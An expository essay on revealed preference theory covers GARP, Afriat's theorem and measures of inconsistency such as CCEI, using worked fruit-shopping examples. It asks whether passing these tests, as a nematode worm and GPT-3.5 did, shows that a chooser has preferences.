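# Does passing revealed-preference tests show that an agent has preferences?

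## Choices, preferences and the question the tests raise

Revealed preference theory is the branch of economics that studies what a record of choices can show about the chooser's preferences. In its main test, economists record what someone picks at various prices and check whether a single, stable ranking of the options could have produced all of those choices. If it could, they say that the chooser behaves as if maximizing something, which they call utility. "Chooser" here means whatever makes the choices, whether a person, an animal, a group or an AI system, and does not imply a mind.

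Economists designed the test with shoppers in mind, but it can also be applied to animals and language models. Katzen, Chung and colleagues (2023), in *The nematode worm C. elegans chooses between bacterial foods*, ran it on a microscopic roundworm with 302 neurons and found that the worm's feeding was consistent with utility maximization. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Emergence of Economic Rationality of GPT*, gave sets of 25 budget decisions to GPT-3.5-Turbo, the language model that then powered ChatGPT. Its choices were more consistent than those of the people who took the same test.

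Both teams are careful to write "as if" when describing the worm and the language model, but the phrase can imply very little. *Maximum Principles in Analytical Economics*, Samuelson's Nobel lecture (1970), applies it to falling objects. An apple drops along the path that minimizes a certain integral, so a physicist can usefully describe it as if it were solving a minimization problem. Nobody concludes that the apple wanted to take that path. When a person fills a basket at the market, though, most of us do conclude that she wanted what she bought. The worm and the language model are somewhere between the apple and the shopper, but all of them get the same description based on the test alone.

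Katzen and colleagues claim that the worm has what they call technical rationality, meaning that its choices are consistent with one another. They distinguish this from psychological rationality, which concerns the reasoning that leads to a choice, and say that showing the first neither presupposes nor establishes the second. The disclaimer is sensible, but it leaves open whether the worm has preferences. A creature might have preferences without reasoning about them, as people often do when they reach for one dish and not another, so a lack of reasoning does not settle whether a chooser prefers anything.

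### Rankings, utility and budgets

In ordinary speech a preference can be a passing inclination, but economists mean a ranking of all the options. Under the standard definition, which Dziewulski, Lanier and Quah (2024) give in *Revealed preference and revealed preference cycles*, this ranking must be complete and transitive. Complete means that for any two options, the chooser ranks one at least as high as the other, so ties are allowed but "I can't compare them" is not. Transitive means that if A ranks at least as high as B, and B at least as high as C, then A ranks at least as high as C.

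A utility function represents such a ranking by assigning each option a number, with higher numbers for options that rank higher. Only the order of the numbers matters. Doubling every number, or adding ten to each, gives a different function but the same ranking, so a utility of 8 is not twice as much of anything as a utility of 4. The function is a compact way of writing the ranking down and need not describe anything inside the chooser.

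Suppose a shopper has $8 to spend on fruit on Monday, when oranges cost $2 and apples cost $1. Economists call any combination of amounts, such as 2 oranges and 4 apples, a bundle, and they call all the bundles she could afford her budget set. Hers includes every bundle that costs $8 or less, such as 4 oranges and no apples, or 8 apples and no oranges.

Suppose she spends her $8 on 3 oranges and 2 apples. She could have bought 2 oranges and 3 apples for $7, so in the theory's terms the bundle she bought is revealed preferred to that one. She could also have spent the remaining dollar on a fourth apple, but she didn't. If she likes more fruit rather than less, 2 oranges and 4 apples is better than 2 oranges and 3 apples, so she must rank her own bundle strictly above 2 oranges and 3 apples.

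On Tuesday the prices swap: oranges cost $1, apples cost $2, and she again has $8. This time she buys 2 oranges and 3 apples. That costs $8, while Monday's bundle of 3 oranges and 2 apples would now have cost her only $7. By the same reasoning she ranks Tuesday's bundle strictly above Monday's. No ranking can put each of two bundles strictly above the other, so no ranking fits both days. (Her pattern looks odd even without the argument, since each day she bought more of whichever fruit was dearer.)

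The contradiction depends on two assumptions that the record of her choices can't confirm. One is that her tastes didn't change overnight. If she simply went off oranges, her choices on Monday and Tuesday reflect different rankings and don't conflict. Experimenters can avoid this problem by collecting all the choices in one sitting. In *GARP for Kids*, Harbaugh, Krause and Berry gave schoolchildren and undergraduates eleven pages, each listing the bundles of potato chips and fruit juice in one budget set, and asked them to circle their favorite on each page. They then picked one page and handed over the bundle circled on it. Any choice could therefore be the one that counted, and all were made within a few minutes.

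The other assumption is that the chooser wants more of something. Dziewulski and colleagues point out that without some restriction of this kind the theory has no testable content, because any record of choices would fit a chooser who is indifferent between all bundles and so gives each the same utility. Economists exclude this case by assuming non-satiation, which means that near any bundle there is another that the chooser would like better. This seems obvious when people are choosing fruit or money, but it is less obvious when the question is whether the chooser wants anything at all.

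A second shopper faces the same prices. On Monday she buys 2 oranges and 4 apples, and on Tuesday 4 oranges and 2 apples. Each bundle costs $10 at the other day's prices, so on neither day could she have afforded the other day's purchase. Her choices therefore don't show how she ranks the two bundles against each other, and they cannot contradict each other. One utility function that fits them is the number of oranges multiplied by the number of apples, because on each day no affordable bundle gives a higher product than the one she bought. Economists call a record like hers rationalizable, meaning that some ranking or utility function of the stated kind would produce it.

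Contradictions can also run through longer chains, as when an agent chooses A over B, B over C, and C over A. The test most researchers now use, the generalized axiom of revealed preference (GARP), rules out any chain of revealed preferences that returns to its starting point and includes at least one strict preference.

### From felt utility to a test on finite records

Revealed preference theory began as an attempt to remove feelings from economics. Hands's *The Road to Rationalization* traces its history from the 1870s, when economists such as William Stanley Jevons took utility to be a quantity of pleasure or pain that a person feels. Critics objected that nobody could observe such a quantity. In the 1930s and 1940s economists turned to rankings, which only order options from better to worse. Rankings didn't require measuring pleasure, but they were still in the consumer's mind.

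The American economist Paul Samuelson went further in a 1938 paper. He complained that even the most modern analysis of demand still showed "vestigial traces of the utility concept", and he set out to build the theory of the consumer on observable choices. Later, in his lecture, he described the utility theory of that time as close to a tautology. When asked what people were maximizing, its defenders answered that however people behaved, they would not have done so unless it gave them the most satisfaction, so no behaviour could count against the theory.

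He found his way out while arguing with one of his teachers about the shape of the curves economists use to draw preferences. He realized that two observations, each a set of prices and the quantities bought at them, can be enough to refute the hypothesis that a buyer is maximizing, as in the fruit example above. His condition, the weak axiom of revealed preference, says that someone who chooses one bundle when she can afford another never chooses the second when she can afford the first.

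Comparing choices two at a time is enough when there are only two goods. With three or more, a chooser can pass every pairwise comparison and still choose A over B, B over C, and C over A. Samuelson suspected that ruling out these longer cycles would solve the problem, but he could not prove it and left the conjecture out of his published work. Hendrik Houthakker proved it in 1950. His strong axiom rules out cycles of any length, and he showed that choices allow no stronger test of utility maximization.

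Both men assumed that the economist knew a consumer's entire demand function, meaning what she would buy at every possible combination of prices and income. In practice, researchers have only a finite list of purchases. Demuynck and Hjertstrand (2019) recount in *Samuelson's Approach to Revealed Preference Theory* that Sydney Afriat took up this case in 1967. He found a condition, slightly looser than Houthakker's, that such a list satisfies exactly when some utility function could have produced it. Afriat's paper was hard to follow. In 1982 Hal Varian restated the condition as GARP, with a complete proof and a fast procedure for checking it, and the test has since become routine.

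Samuelson wanted to do without utility, yet the central theorem in the tradition he started gives the conditions under which a utility function exists. Hands argues that each new version of consumer theory was supposed to rest more firmly on observation than the last, but that economists never agreed on what they were observing or how the words "preference" and "utility" connected to it.

### Three meanings of "has preferences"

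A report that a worm passes a revealed-preference test can seem either startling or trivial because it is unsettled whether passing shows that the worm has preferences. The answer depends on what "has preferences" means, and people who write about these tests use the phrase in at least three ways.

On the consistency reading, a chooser has preferences if some ranking fits its recorded choices, and talk of preferences only summarises behaviour. *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics* (Dietrich and List, 2012) describes a similar position, behaviourism, on which preferences and beliefs are "nothing but constructs re-describing people's behaviour". The shopper who bought 2 oranges and 4 apples on Monday, and the reverse on Tuesday, has preferences in this sense. The shopper who contradicted herself does not, or at least no ranking fits her record.

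On the dispositional reading, a preference is a stable tendency to choose that also covers choices nobody has observed yet. Similarly, a wine glass is fragile even if no one ever drops it, because it would break if someone did. Guala defends a version of this view in *Preferences*. He holds that preferences are dispositions that depend on the chooser's beliefs, and that very different underlying causes can produce the same disposition, just as glass and dry biscuit are fragile for different reasons.

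The consistent shopper shows why the dispositional reading requires more than a consistent record. Her two purchases fit the rule "multiply oranges by apples", under which she always spends half her money on each fruit. They also fit a different rule, which scores a bundle twice, once with oranges counting double and once with apples counting double, and takes the lower score. Suppose that on Wednesday oranges cost $3, apples cost $1, and she has her usual $8. Under the multiplying rule she spends $4 on oranges and $4 on apples. Under the other rule she buys 8 apples and no oranges. Her two purchases don't show which she will do, or even that she will do either, since a person with no settled tendency can choose consistently for two days. The purchases are enough to satisfy the consistency reading, but establishing a disposition would take observations over many more days.

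On the mentalist reading, a preference is an inner evaluative state that ranks the options and explains the choices. Dietrich and List, who defend mentalism, compare mental states to unobservable things in physics, such as electrons, which scientists infer from their effects but which are real and explain those effects. On this view, it matters what makes the choices consistent. Harbaugh and colleagues tried out their chips-and-juice experiment on economics graduate students and faculty, who knew the theory and worried more about embarrassing themselves than about getting the snacks they liked. Most of them chose the extreme bundles at the ends of the lists because they knew this would guarantee a pass. They passed, so some ranking of chips and juice fits their choices, but it was not the ranking they would have given if asked what they felt like eating.

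The three readings can lead to different conclusions about the same chooser, as an example from the language-model study shows. Chen and colleagues found that GPT-3.5's choices were significantly less consistent when prices were quoted as points per unit of a good instead of units per point, although the budget sets were the same. On the consistency reading, these are two separate records, each judged on its own. Someone who holds the dispositional reading will want to know why a tendency to choose between goods should depend on how the price is written. A mentalist will treat both scores as indirect evidence and ask what inside the model produced them.

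## What GARP requires and what Afriat's theorem proves

On all three readings, the evidence starts with a list of purchases that passes GARP. The axiom is a condition on what bundles cost, and anyone can check it by hand for a short list. Afriat's theorem turns a pass into a claim about utility, but it is easy to credit the theorem with more than it proves.

### Three axioms about cost

The bundle (2, 3) contains 2 apples and 3 oranges. Prices are listed in the same order, so at prices (1, 2) this bundle costs 2 × 1 + 3 × 2 = $8. The axioms use two relations. When someone buys bundle x, x is revealed preferred to any bundle y that would have cost no more than x at that day's prices, which economists write x R y. If y would have cost less than x, then x is also strictly revealed preferred to y, or x P y.

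Despite their names, both relations only compare costs. An economist interprets them as preferences by applying the reasoning from the fruit example, reading x R y as "she ranks x at least as high as y" and x P y as "she ranks x higher".

In this notation, Samuelson's weak axiom (WARP) rules out having both x R y and y R x when x and y are different bundles. Houthakker's strong axiom (SARP) also rules out longer loops of R, unless all the bundles in the loop are the same. GARP rules out only loops that contain at least one P.

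GARP allows some choices that WARP and SARP rule out. Suppose apples and oranges both cost $1 and a shopper has $6. One day she buys four apples and two oranges, and the next day she buys two apples and four oranges. Each bundle costs $6 on both days, so each is revealed preferred to the other, and she fails WARP and SARP. But someone who wants six pieces of fruit and doesn't care which kind could shop this way. She passes GARP because neither bundle was ever cheaper than the other. According to Dziewulski and colleagues, SARP tests whether a chooser has a single best bundle in every budget, while GARP allows several bundles to tie for best.

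The gap between checking pairs and checking chains takes three goods to show. A shopper has $2 and buys one piece of fruit at a time:

- She buys an apple for $2 when an orange costs $1 and a pear costs $3.
- She buys an orange for $2 when a pear costs $1 and an apple costs $3.
- She buys a pear for $2 when an apple costs $1 and an orange costs $3.

So the apple is strictly revealed preferred to the orange, the orange to the pear, and the pear to the apple. No two purchases conflict, because whenever she chose one fruit over another, she could not afford the first on the day she bought the second. She passes WARP, but the three purchases together fail both SARP and GARP.

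(The names are not used consistently. Dziewulski and colleagues use "WARP" for the pairs-only version of GARP, which others call WGARP.)

### Running the test

To test for GARP, an analyst first calculates what every purchased bundle would have cost on every day and records each R and P relation. The analyst then extends R along chains, so that if x leads to y and y leads to z, x leads to z. The data violate GARP if there is any pair where x leads to y but y P x.

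The shopper who contradicted herself in the earlier example fails GARP. She bought (2, 3) at prices (1, 2) and (3, 2) at prices (2, 1), spending $8 each time when the other bundle would have cost $7. So (2, 3) P (3, 2) and (3, 2) P (2, 3). These two comparisons are enough to show the violation, so we don't need to check longer chains.

The consistent shopper bought (4, 2) on Monday and (2, 4) on Tuesday at the same prices. Give her one more trip, on Friday, when both fruits cost $1 and she spends $5 on (3, 2). The costs are:

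| Day and purchase | Cost of (4, 2) | Cost of (2, 4) | Cost of (3, 2) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Monday, prices (1, 2), buys (4, 2) | 8 | 10 | 7 |
| Tuesday, prices (2, 1), buys (2, 4) | 10 | 8 | 8 |
| Friday, prices (1, 1), buys (3, 2) | 6 | 6 | 5 |

On Monday she spent $8 and (3, 2) would have cost $7, so (4, 2) P (3, 2). On Tuesday (3, 2) would have cost exactly what she spent, so (2, 4) R (3, 2) but not (2, 4) P (3, 2). On Friday both of the other bundles were too expensive, so (3, 2) is not revealed preferred to either. She passes because no chain of revealed preferences returns to its starting bundle.

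A long list of purchases has far too many possible loops to check one by one. *Two New Proofs of Afriat's Theorem* (Fostel, Scarf and Todd, 2003) describes Varian's solution, which uses a standard algorithm to extend R along all the chains at once. The number of steps grows with the cube of the number of purchases, so 25 purchases take about 16,000 steps, which a computer finishes in no noticeable time.

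### The theorem and its inequalities

Afriat's theorem states that the following four conditions on a finite list of purchases are equivalent, so a list that meets one of them meets them all:

1. Some complete and transitive ranking that satisfies non-satiation rationalizes the list.
2. The list satisfies GARP.
3. There is a number u and a positive number λ for each purchase such that, for any two purchases s and t, uₛ ≤ uₜ + λₜ × (what bundle s would have cost at t's prices, minus what bundle t cost).
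4. Some continuous, concave and strictly increasing utility function rationalizes the list.

The inequalities in the third condition have a natural interpretation, in which uₜ is the utility of the bundle bought on day t and λₜ is the utility that one more dollar would have been worth that day. If another bundle would have cost $2 more that day, its utility can be at most 2λₜ higher than that of the bundle she bought. If it would have cost $1 less, its utility must be at least λₜ lower.

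For the consistent shopper, all six inequalities hold when u is 0 for Monday, 0 for Tuesday and −1 for Friday, and every λ is 1. At Monday's prices, the bundle (2, 4) cost $2 more than her purchase and (3, 2) cost $1 less, which requires 0 ≤ 2 and −1 ≤ −1. At Tuesday's prices, (4, 2) cost $2 more than her purchase and (3, 2) cost the same, which requires 0 ≤ 2 and −1 ≤ 0. At Friday's prices, each of the other two bundles cost $1 more than her purchase, so both inequalities require 0 ≤ −1 + 1.

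No numbers satisfy the inequalities for the inconsistent shopper. On each day, the bundle she rejected cost $1 less than the one she bought, so the inequalities require u₂ ≤ u₁ − λ₁ and u₁ ≤ u₂ − λ₂. Adding them gives λ₁ + λ₂ ≤ 0, which is impossible because λ₁ and λ₂ must both be positive.

Once the numbers exist, they give a utility function directly. Each purchase contributes one expression: its u, plus λ times the difference between what a bundle (x, y) would cost that day and what she spent. The utility of a bundle is the smallest of these. For the consistent shopper,

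U(x, y) = min{x + 2y − 8, 2x + y − 8, x + y − 6}.

Her Monday bundle (4, 2) gives 0, 2 and 0, so its utility is 0. Tuesday's (2, 4) gives 2, 0 and 0, so its utility is also 0. Friday's (3, 2) gives −1, 0 and −1, so its utility is −1. Each time, this was the highest utility she could afford. On Monday every affordable bundle had x + 2y ≤ 8, so the Monday expression, and therefore U, was at most 0. The same argument with 2x + y covers Tuesday. On Friday every affordable bundle had x + y ≤ 5, so U was at most −1.

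### Why it is true

A utility function that satisfies the last condition obviously supplies a ranking that satisfies the first, so the proof has three steps left.

Suppose she chooses according to a ranking and buys x when y is strictly cheaper. By non-satiation, some bundle she ranks above y is close enough to y that she could afford it too. She bought x instead, so she ranks x at least as high as that bundle, and therefore above y. Thus R always means "at least as high" and P always means "higher". A loop containing a P would rank a bundle above itself, which is impossible, so her choices satisfy GARP.

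Getting from GARP to the numbers is the hard part, but Fostel and colleagues give a short argument for lists in which no other bundle ever costs exactly as much as the one she bought that day. GARP guarantees that such a list has a bottom purchase, one that is revealed preferred to none of the others. If every purchase were revealed preferred to another, you could step from any bundle to one that was cheaper on the day she bought the first, and keep going in the same way. Because the list is finite, you would eventually return to a bundle you had already visited, completing a loop that GARP forbids.

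We first set the bottom purchase aside and find numbers for the rest. We then give the bottom purchase a u low enough to satisfy the other purchases' inequalities, and then a λ high enough to satisfy its own. Raising λ always works because every other bundle cost more at the bottom purchase's prices. This method produced the numbers above, where Friday's purchase is at the bottom. If u = 0 and λ = 1 for Monday and Tuesday, Monday's inequality requires Friday's u to be −1 or less, and Friday's own inequalities then require a λ of at least 1.

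If another bundle costs the same as the bottom purchase, raising λ has no effect, because λ multiplies a cost difference of zero. Fostel and colleagues note that Afriat's proof is correct only when there are no such ties. Varian and W. Erwin Diewert gave proofs that allow for ties.

The last step builds a utility function from the numbers. The construction is the one I just illustrated for the shopper, and it works the same way for any list.

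In Afriat's construction, an economist computes every u and λ from the shopper's receipts after the purchases. No step involves the shopper consulting a utility function.

### Many functions fit the same list

The theorem proves that a suitable utility function exists but doesn't single one out. Fostel and colleagues warn against "imputing too much meaning" to the function that the recipe produces. They show that when none of the bundles she bought was affordable on a day she bought another, the utility numbers can rank those bundles in any order.

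The consistent shopper's list is slightly more informative than that, but it still leaves a good deal open. Each of these functions fits all three of her purchases:

| Utility function | (4, 2) | (2, 4) | (3, 2) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| min{x + 2y − 8, 2x + y − 8, x + y − 6} | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| min{x + 2y − 7, 2x + y − 8, x + y − 5} | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| min{x + 2y − 8, 2x + y − 7, 2x + 2y − 11} | 0 | 1 | −1 |

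If she is offered a choice between (4, 2) and (2, 4), the three functions make different predictions: she is indifferent, she takes (4, 2), or she takes (2, 4). She bought both of these bundles, so the predictions can differ even for bundles in the data. Every function that fits the data ranks (4, 2) above (3, 2) and ranks (2, 4) at least as high as (3, 2), which are the comparisons in the cost table.

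Forecasting therefore needs a further hypothesis. Nishimura, Ok and Quah (2016), in *A Comprehensive Approach to Revealed Preference Theory*, describe the observed budgets as a sample from a larger collection, with the hypothesis that the same ranking governs all of it. Someone who holds the dispositional reading cares about that hypothesis. A GARP violation in the sample would refute it, but a pass doesn't prove it.

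### Concavity comes free

The first of the theorem's conditions requires only a non-satiated ranking, but the last gives a utility function that is also concave. Concavity implies, among other things, that a mixture of two equally good bundles is at least as good as either. Passing the test does not confirm this apparently substantive claim about taste.

A shopper who dislikes mixing fruit and has utility x² + y² will buy only apples or only oranges on any budget, whichever is cheaper. Another shopper, who doesn't mind mixing and just wants as many pieces of fruit as possible, has utility x + y. She also does best by spending everything on the cheaper fruit. The first shopper's choices therefore always fit the utility function x + y, which is concave. At fixed prices per unit, a dislike of mixtures is never the only possible explanation for a shopper's choices. Samuelson wrote in 1950 that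 such regions of a person's preferences are "shrouded in eternal darkness".

Polisson and Renou (2016), in *Afriat's Theorem and Samuelson's 'Eternal Darkness'*, trace the result to two features of the set-up: the list is finite, and only the order of the utility numbers matters. An economist can therefore space the numbers as she likes, and she can always get a concave function by making the gaps shrink fast enough towards the top. In their worked example, three bundles get utilities of 0, 1/2 and 3/4. When people choose between gambles and are assumed to maximize expected utility, the sizes of the gaps matter as well as the order. The economist can then no longer space the numbers freely, so choices can refute concavity.

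Even with ordinary budgets, choices that satisfy GARP may not fit any smooth utility function. Dziewulski and colleagues point out that if someone buys the same bundle at two different price ratios, a utility function that fits may need a kink at that bundle.

### Where the test gets its content

Indifference between all bundles fits any record of purchases, including that of the inconsistent shopper, who failed GARP. If every bundle has a utility of 0, nothing she could afford was better than what she bought.

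Her failure therefore shows that no ranking with non-satiation fits. The proof uses that assumption to get from "y was cheaper" to "she ranks y lower". Without it, P implies no more than R, and the bundles in any loop could all be tied. The earlier statement that no ranking fits her record left out this assumption, and the consistency reading needs the same correction. If "has preferences" meant only that some ranking fits the recorded choices, every chooser would have preferences, including one that decides by tossing a coin.

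A pass has the same limitation, because a chooser that cares about nothing could have produced any list, whether it passes GARP or fails. The utility function in the theorem is strictly increasing because the theorem requires the λs to be positive. So the test assumes that the chooser would like more of something, and checks whether its choices are consistent given that assumption. The assumption is safe for a hungry shopper, but passing GARP doesn't answer someone who doubts that the chooser wants anything.

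In principle, an experimenter could check the assumption separately, because a chooser that always wants more should spend its whole budget, and unspent money would count against the assumption. But most experiments require subjects to spend everything, or offer only bundles that use up the budget. Where subjects are free to underspend, the evidence is hard to interpret. Cosaert and Demuynck (2013), in *Revealed preference theory for finite choice sets*, cite an experiment by Aurelio Mattei in which 100 business students divided budgets among eight goods. Even with a computer warning them, 47 spent less than 99 percent of the money. Cosaert and Demuynck suspect that the students found it too much trouble to make the sums come out exactly, which is more plausible than 47 students having all the goods they wanted.

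### With two goods, pairs are enough

The apple, orange and pear example needed three goods. In 1958 Hugh Rose proved that with only two goods, any list that satisfies WARP also satisfies SARP. Banerjee and Murphy (2006) used the corresponding fact about GARP to simplify the test in *A simplified test for preference rationality of two-commodity choice*.

Cherchye, Demuynck and De Rock explain why in *Transitivity of preferences*. If we divide each day's prices by what the shopper spent that day, every budget becomes $1. We can then plot each day as a point, with the price of apples across and the price of oranges up. Among any three days, the point with the middle apple price lies on, directly above or directly below the line joining the other two. That day's prices are therefore both at least as high, or both at least as low, as some weighted average of the other two days' prices.

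Now suppose there is a loop x₁ R x₂ R x₃ R x₁, and that day 1 is the middle day and lies below the line. She could afford x₃ on day 2, because x₂ R x₃, and on day 3, because she bought it. So x₃ costs at most $1 at any average of those two days' prices, and also at day 1's prices, which are no higher than one of those averages. That gives x₁ R x₃. Since x₃ R x₁ as well, days 1 and 3 already form a loop, and comparing pairs would have caught it. A similar argument works when day 1 lies above the line. With three goods the argument can fail, because a day's prices can be higher than the average for one good and lower for another, as in the example with the pear.

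Transitivity is half of the definition of a preference, but many laboratory tests, including the one with chips and juice, use only two goods. In those tests a chooser that is consistent over every pair cannot fail on a longer chain, so the results contain no separate evidence that its preferences are transitive. With more goods, a chooser can be consistent over every pair and still fail on a longer chain, because it has no single ranking. *The Theory of Weak Revealed Preference* (Aguiar, Hjertstrand and Serrano, 2019) shows that a chooser that passes the pairs-only version of GARP behaves as if it had a different utility function for each pair of situations it compares, and combined them cautiously.

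### Menus instead of budgets

Afriat's theorem assumes that the chooser can buy any amount of each good, including fractions. The schoolchildren in the chips-and-juice experiment picked from a short list on each page. Such a list may have no bundle near a given one, so non-satiation cannot be applied. Cosaert and Demuynck replace it with monotonicity, and find that the choice between its strong and weak versions matters. Strong monotonicity means that more of any one good is better. Weak monotonicity means that more of every good is better, but more of one good alone is only guaranteed to be no worse.

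Suppose that the goods are left and right gloves. From a menu of (4, 2) and (2, 4), someone takes (2, 4). From a menu of (2, 4) and (3, 2), she takes (3, 2). Under strong monotonicity these choices are contradictory, because (4, 2) is better than (3, 2), which she ranks at least as high as (2, 4), which she ranks at least as high as (4, 2). She also fails GARP if we put each menu on a budget line. But each of the three bundles makes exactly two pairs of gloves, so a person who cares only about pairs has no reason to choose differently. The problem would not come up with a full budget line, because she could have had three pairs by buying (3, 3), which wasn't on the menu.

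So a sensible person choosing from menus can fail GARP. Cosaert and Demuynck give conditions under which GARP is still the right test. All the bundles on a menu must lie on one budget line, and whenever a bundle from another menu costs less than that budget, the menu must include a bundle larger than that one. The chips-and-juice menus meet these conditions, so GARP tests correctly for strong monotonicity there, though a child with glove-like tastes could still fail. With menus, concavity also adds a restriction, because some choices fit a weakly monotone utility function but no concave one.

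Nishimura and colleagues extend the theorem further, from bundles of goods to any set of options, provided that the economist supplies a dominance order, meaning a list of comparisons on which everyone agrees. For bundles it could be "more is better", and for lotteries it could be "a better chance of the larger prizes is better". The test then looks for loops that combine choices with these agreed comparisons, at least one of which is strict. If the economist supplies no such comparisons, indifference among all options again fits every record.

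With options such as tea, coffee and milk, there may be no agreed comparisons to supply. Marcel Richter's 1966 theorem instead relies on the assumption that the chosen options are exactly the best ones on the menu, so anything the chooser leaves is strictly worse. His congruence axiom requires that if a chain of choices leads from x to y, and the chooser takes y from a menu that includes x, then the chooser also takes x from that menu. This test works if the experimenter records every option the chooser would accept. If the experimenter records only one pick per menu, someone who likes tea and coffee equally can fail by picking tea from one menu that offers both and coffee from another.

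## How failures are measured and what a failure shows

A list of purchases either passes GARP or fails it, so someone whose choices conflict once, over a few cents, gets the same result as someone whose choices conflict on every shopping trip. Real data almost always fail, according to Dean's lecture notes, *Testing for Rationality* (2015), because one conflict is enough to fail the whole list. Few economists conclude from this that almost nobody has preferences. *Are consumers rational?* argues that it is more useful to ask whether people come close enough to maximizing utility for the model to be a good approximation. Answering that requires a measure of how badly a list fails.

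### Four measures of failure

The most common measure of failure is the critical cost efficiency index (CCEI), which Afriat proposed in the early 1970s. It relaxes the test by shrinking the budgets. If the economist shrinks an $8 budget to 90 percent, the test treats the shopper as preferring her bundle only to those that would have cost $7.20 or less. Smaller budgets leave fewer comparisons that could contradict each other. The CCEI is the largest fraction of the budgets at which no contradictions remain.

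The inconsistent shopper spent $8 on each bundle when she could have bought the other for $7. Her purchases contradict each other until the budgets shrink to $7, so her CCEI is 7/8, or 0.875.

Echenique, Lee and Shum (2011), in *The Money Pump as a Measure of Revealed Preference Violations*, instead ask how much money a trader could make from the shopper. If the two sets of prices keep alternating, the trader can buy each of her bundles for $7 on the day she buys the other one, then sell it to her for $8 on the day she wants it. He makes $2 for every $16 she spends, so her money pump index is 12.5 percent. For a longer loop, the economist adds up the differences between what the shopper spent each day and what the next bundle in the loop would have cost that day.

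The Houtman-Maks index, from 1985, is the size of the largest set of choices that contains no contradiction, which for this shopper is one purchase out of two. It doesn't take money into account. Varian's index can shrink each budget by a different amount. Here, leaving Monday's budget alone and shrinking Tuesday's to just under 7/8 of its size removes the contradiction. The resulting list of fractions shows which purchases cause the contradiction, but an economist who wants one number has to decide how to combine them. The smallest fraction is about 0.875 and the average is about 0.94.

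The measures can disagree, as three short lists show.

| Purchases | Spent each time | Cost of the other bundle | CCEI | Money pump index |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (2, 3) at (1, 2); (3, 2) at (2, 1) | $8 | $7 and $7 | 0.875 | 12.5% |
| (4, 8) at (0.50, 1); (10, 0) at (1, 0.50) | $10 | $5 and $8 | 0.80 | 35% |
| (4, 4) at (2, 1); (2, 5) at (1, 2) | $12 | $9 and $12 | 1 | 12.5% |

In the middle row, the CCEI depends only on the smallest cut to the budgets that breaks the loop, which is $2. The money pump index also counts the $5 difference on the other day.

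The last row fails GARP. (4, 4) is strictly revealed preferred to (2, 5), and (2, 5) is revealed preferred to (4, 4) because they cost the same on the second day. But any reduction in the budgets breaks that tie, so the CCEI is a perfect 1. The example comes from *Goodness-of-fit and utility estimation* (Lanier and Quah, 2024), which proves that every measure has a problem of this kind. If the shopper had bought 3.99 apples and 4.02 oranges instead of four of each, she would have spent the same $12 and passed. So a measure must either jump when her purchase changes this slightly or give a perfect score to some lists that fail. The CCEI and Varian's index never jump. The Houtman-Maks index does, and so does the money pump index, as noted in *Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026), which considers these measures as scores for AI systems. Andrews also shows that an experimenter can avoid the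 problem by drawing prices at random from a continuous range, provided that the chooser always spends its whole budget, because exact ties then have zero probability.

The CCEI is popular largely because it is easy to compute. Echenique and colleagues had 26 observations for each household, which allows about 4 × 10²⁵ loops. They summarized each household by the mean or median of their index across its loops. In a comment on the paper, Smeulders, Cherchye and colleagues (2013) showed that calculating either is impractical for large datasets.

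### Where 0.95 comes from

Researchers often treat a CCEI of 0.95 as close enough to consistent. The threshold comes from Varian (1990), *Goodness-of-Fit for Revealed Preference Tests*, who chose it "perhaps for sentimental reasons". He was alluding to the 95 percent confidence level in statistics, but a CCEI is a fraction of a budget, not a limit on how often a test rejects a true hypothesis.

Varian used it on data from 38 long-term patients at Central Islip State Hospital. The patients earned tokens by working and spent them on things like cigarettes, candy and admission to dances. Over seven weeks the experimenters halved and doubled prices, so that relative prices varied by a factor of four. Nine patients violated GARP. Varian calculated an efficiency for each week's choices, and only 5 of the 266 fell below 0.95. (His paper gives the total as 256, but 38 patients times 7 weeks is 266.)

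The threshold matters more for deciding which patients count as consistent. For these data, each patient's CCEI equals the lowest of his or her weekly efficiencies. Nine patients fail at a threshold of 1, four at 0.95 and one at 0.90. The theory gives no reason to prefer one of these thresholds over the others. Some sets of budgets also make a high score easy to get by chance, which makes it weaker evidence of consistency.

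### Whether the CCEI measures waste

Researchers often describe a CCEI of 0.80 as wasting 20 percent of one's income. Echenique (2021), in *On the Meaning of the Critical Cost Efficiency Index*, objects that waste means one could have gotten the same benefit for less money, and that an economist can't use utility to measure the benefit when no utility function fits the choices. The 20 percent also can't be the saving available on the same bundles. In the middle row of the table, the shopper could have bought both bundles for $13 instead of $20 by swapping the days she bought them, a saving of 35 percent, but her CCEI is 0.80.

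*Rationalizability, Cost-Rationalizability, and Afriat's Efficiency Index* (Polisson and Quah, 2024) defends a more careful version, in which the shopper aims for a certain level of utility each day but may spend more than she needs to reach it. Suppose the inconsistent shopper ranks (2, 3) at least as high as (3, 2). Then on Tuesday, when she paid $8 for (3, 2), she could have done at least as well for $7. If she ranks (3, 2) higher, she overspent on Monday instead. Either way, she overspent by at least $1 on one of the days, but this doesn't show that she overspent on both.

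Her CCEI of 0.875 therefore means that under any utility function she wastes about an eighth of her budget or more on at least one day, and that under some utility function she never wastes much more than that. On the most favourable ranking she wasted about $1 of the $16 she spent, or 6 percent. *Ever since Ellsberg* (2026) still describes this as leaving money on the table, but says "up to" that fraction of each budget, which is defensible.

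Even with this interpretation, the CCEI is a poor way to rank choosers. In one of Echenique's examples, Alice and Bob have the same two sets of tastes. Under one they spend 90 percent of their money on the first good, and under the other they spend 90 percent on the second. Alice switches to her other tastes for one purchase in ten, while Bob switches every time. At Echenique's prices, both have a CCEI of 0.8. The Houtman-Maks index distinguishes them, since Alice's purchases become consistent after dropping one, while Bob's require dropping five. In another example, the chooser with less stable tastes gets the higher CCEI, though this depends on how the distance between two sets of tastes is measured, and Echenique grants that his measure is arbitrary. He recommends reporting several measures together, which seems right, particularly for claims that one chooser is more rational than another.

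### What a failure rejects

A failure proves that no ranking with non-satiation fits the list as the economist recorded it. To conclude that the chooser has no preferences, the economist must also assume that the chooser's tastes didn't change, that the list describes the goods and prices correctly, and that the chooser noticed its options and picked the one it meant to. When a list fails, at least one of these assumptions is false, or the chooser has no preferences of the kind the theory describes.

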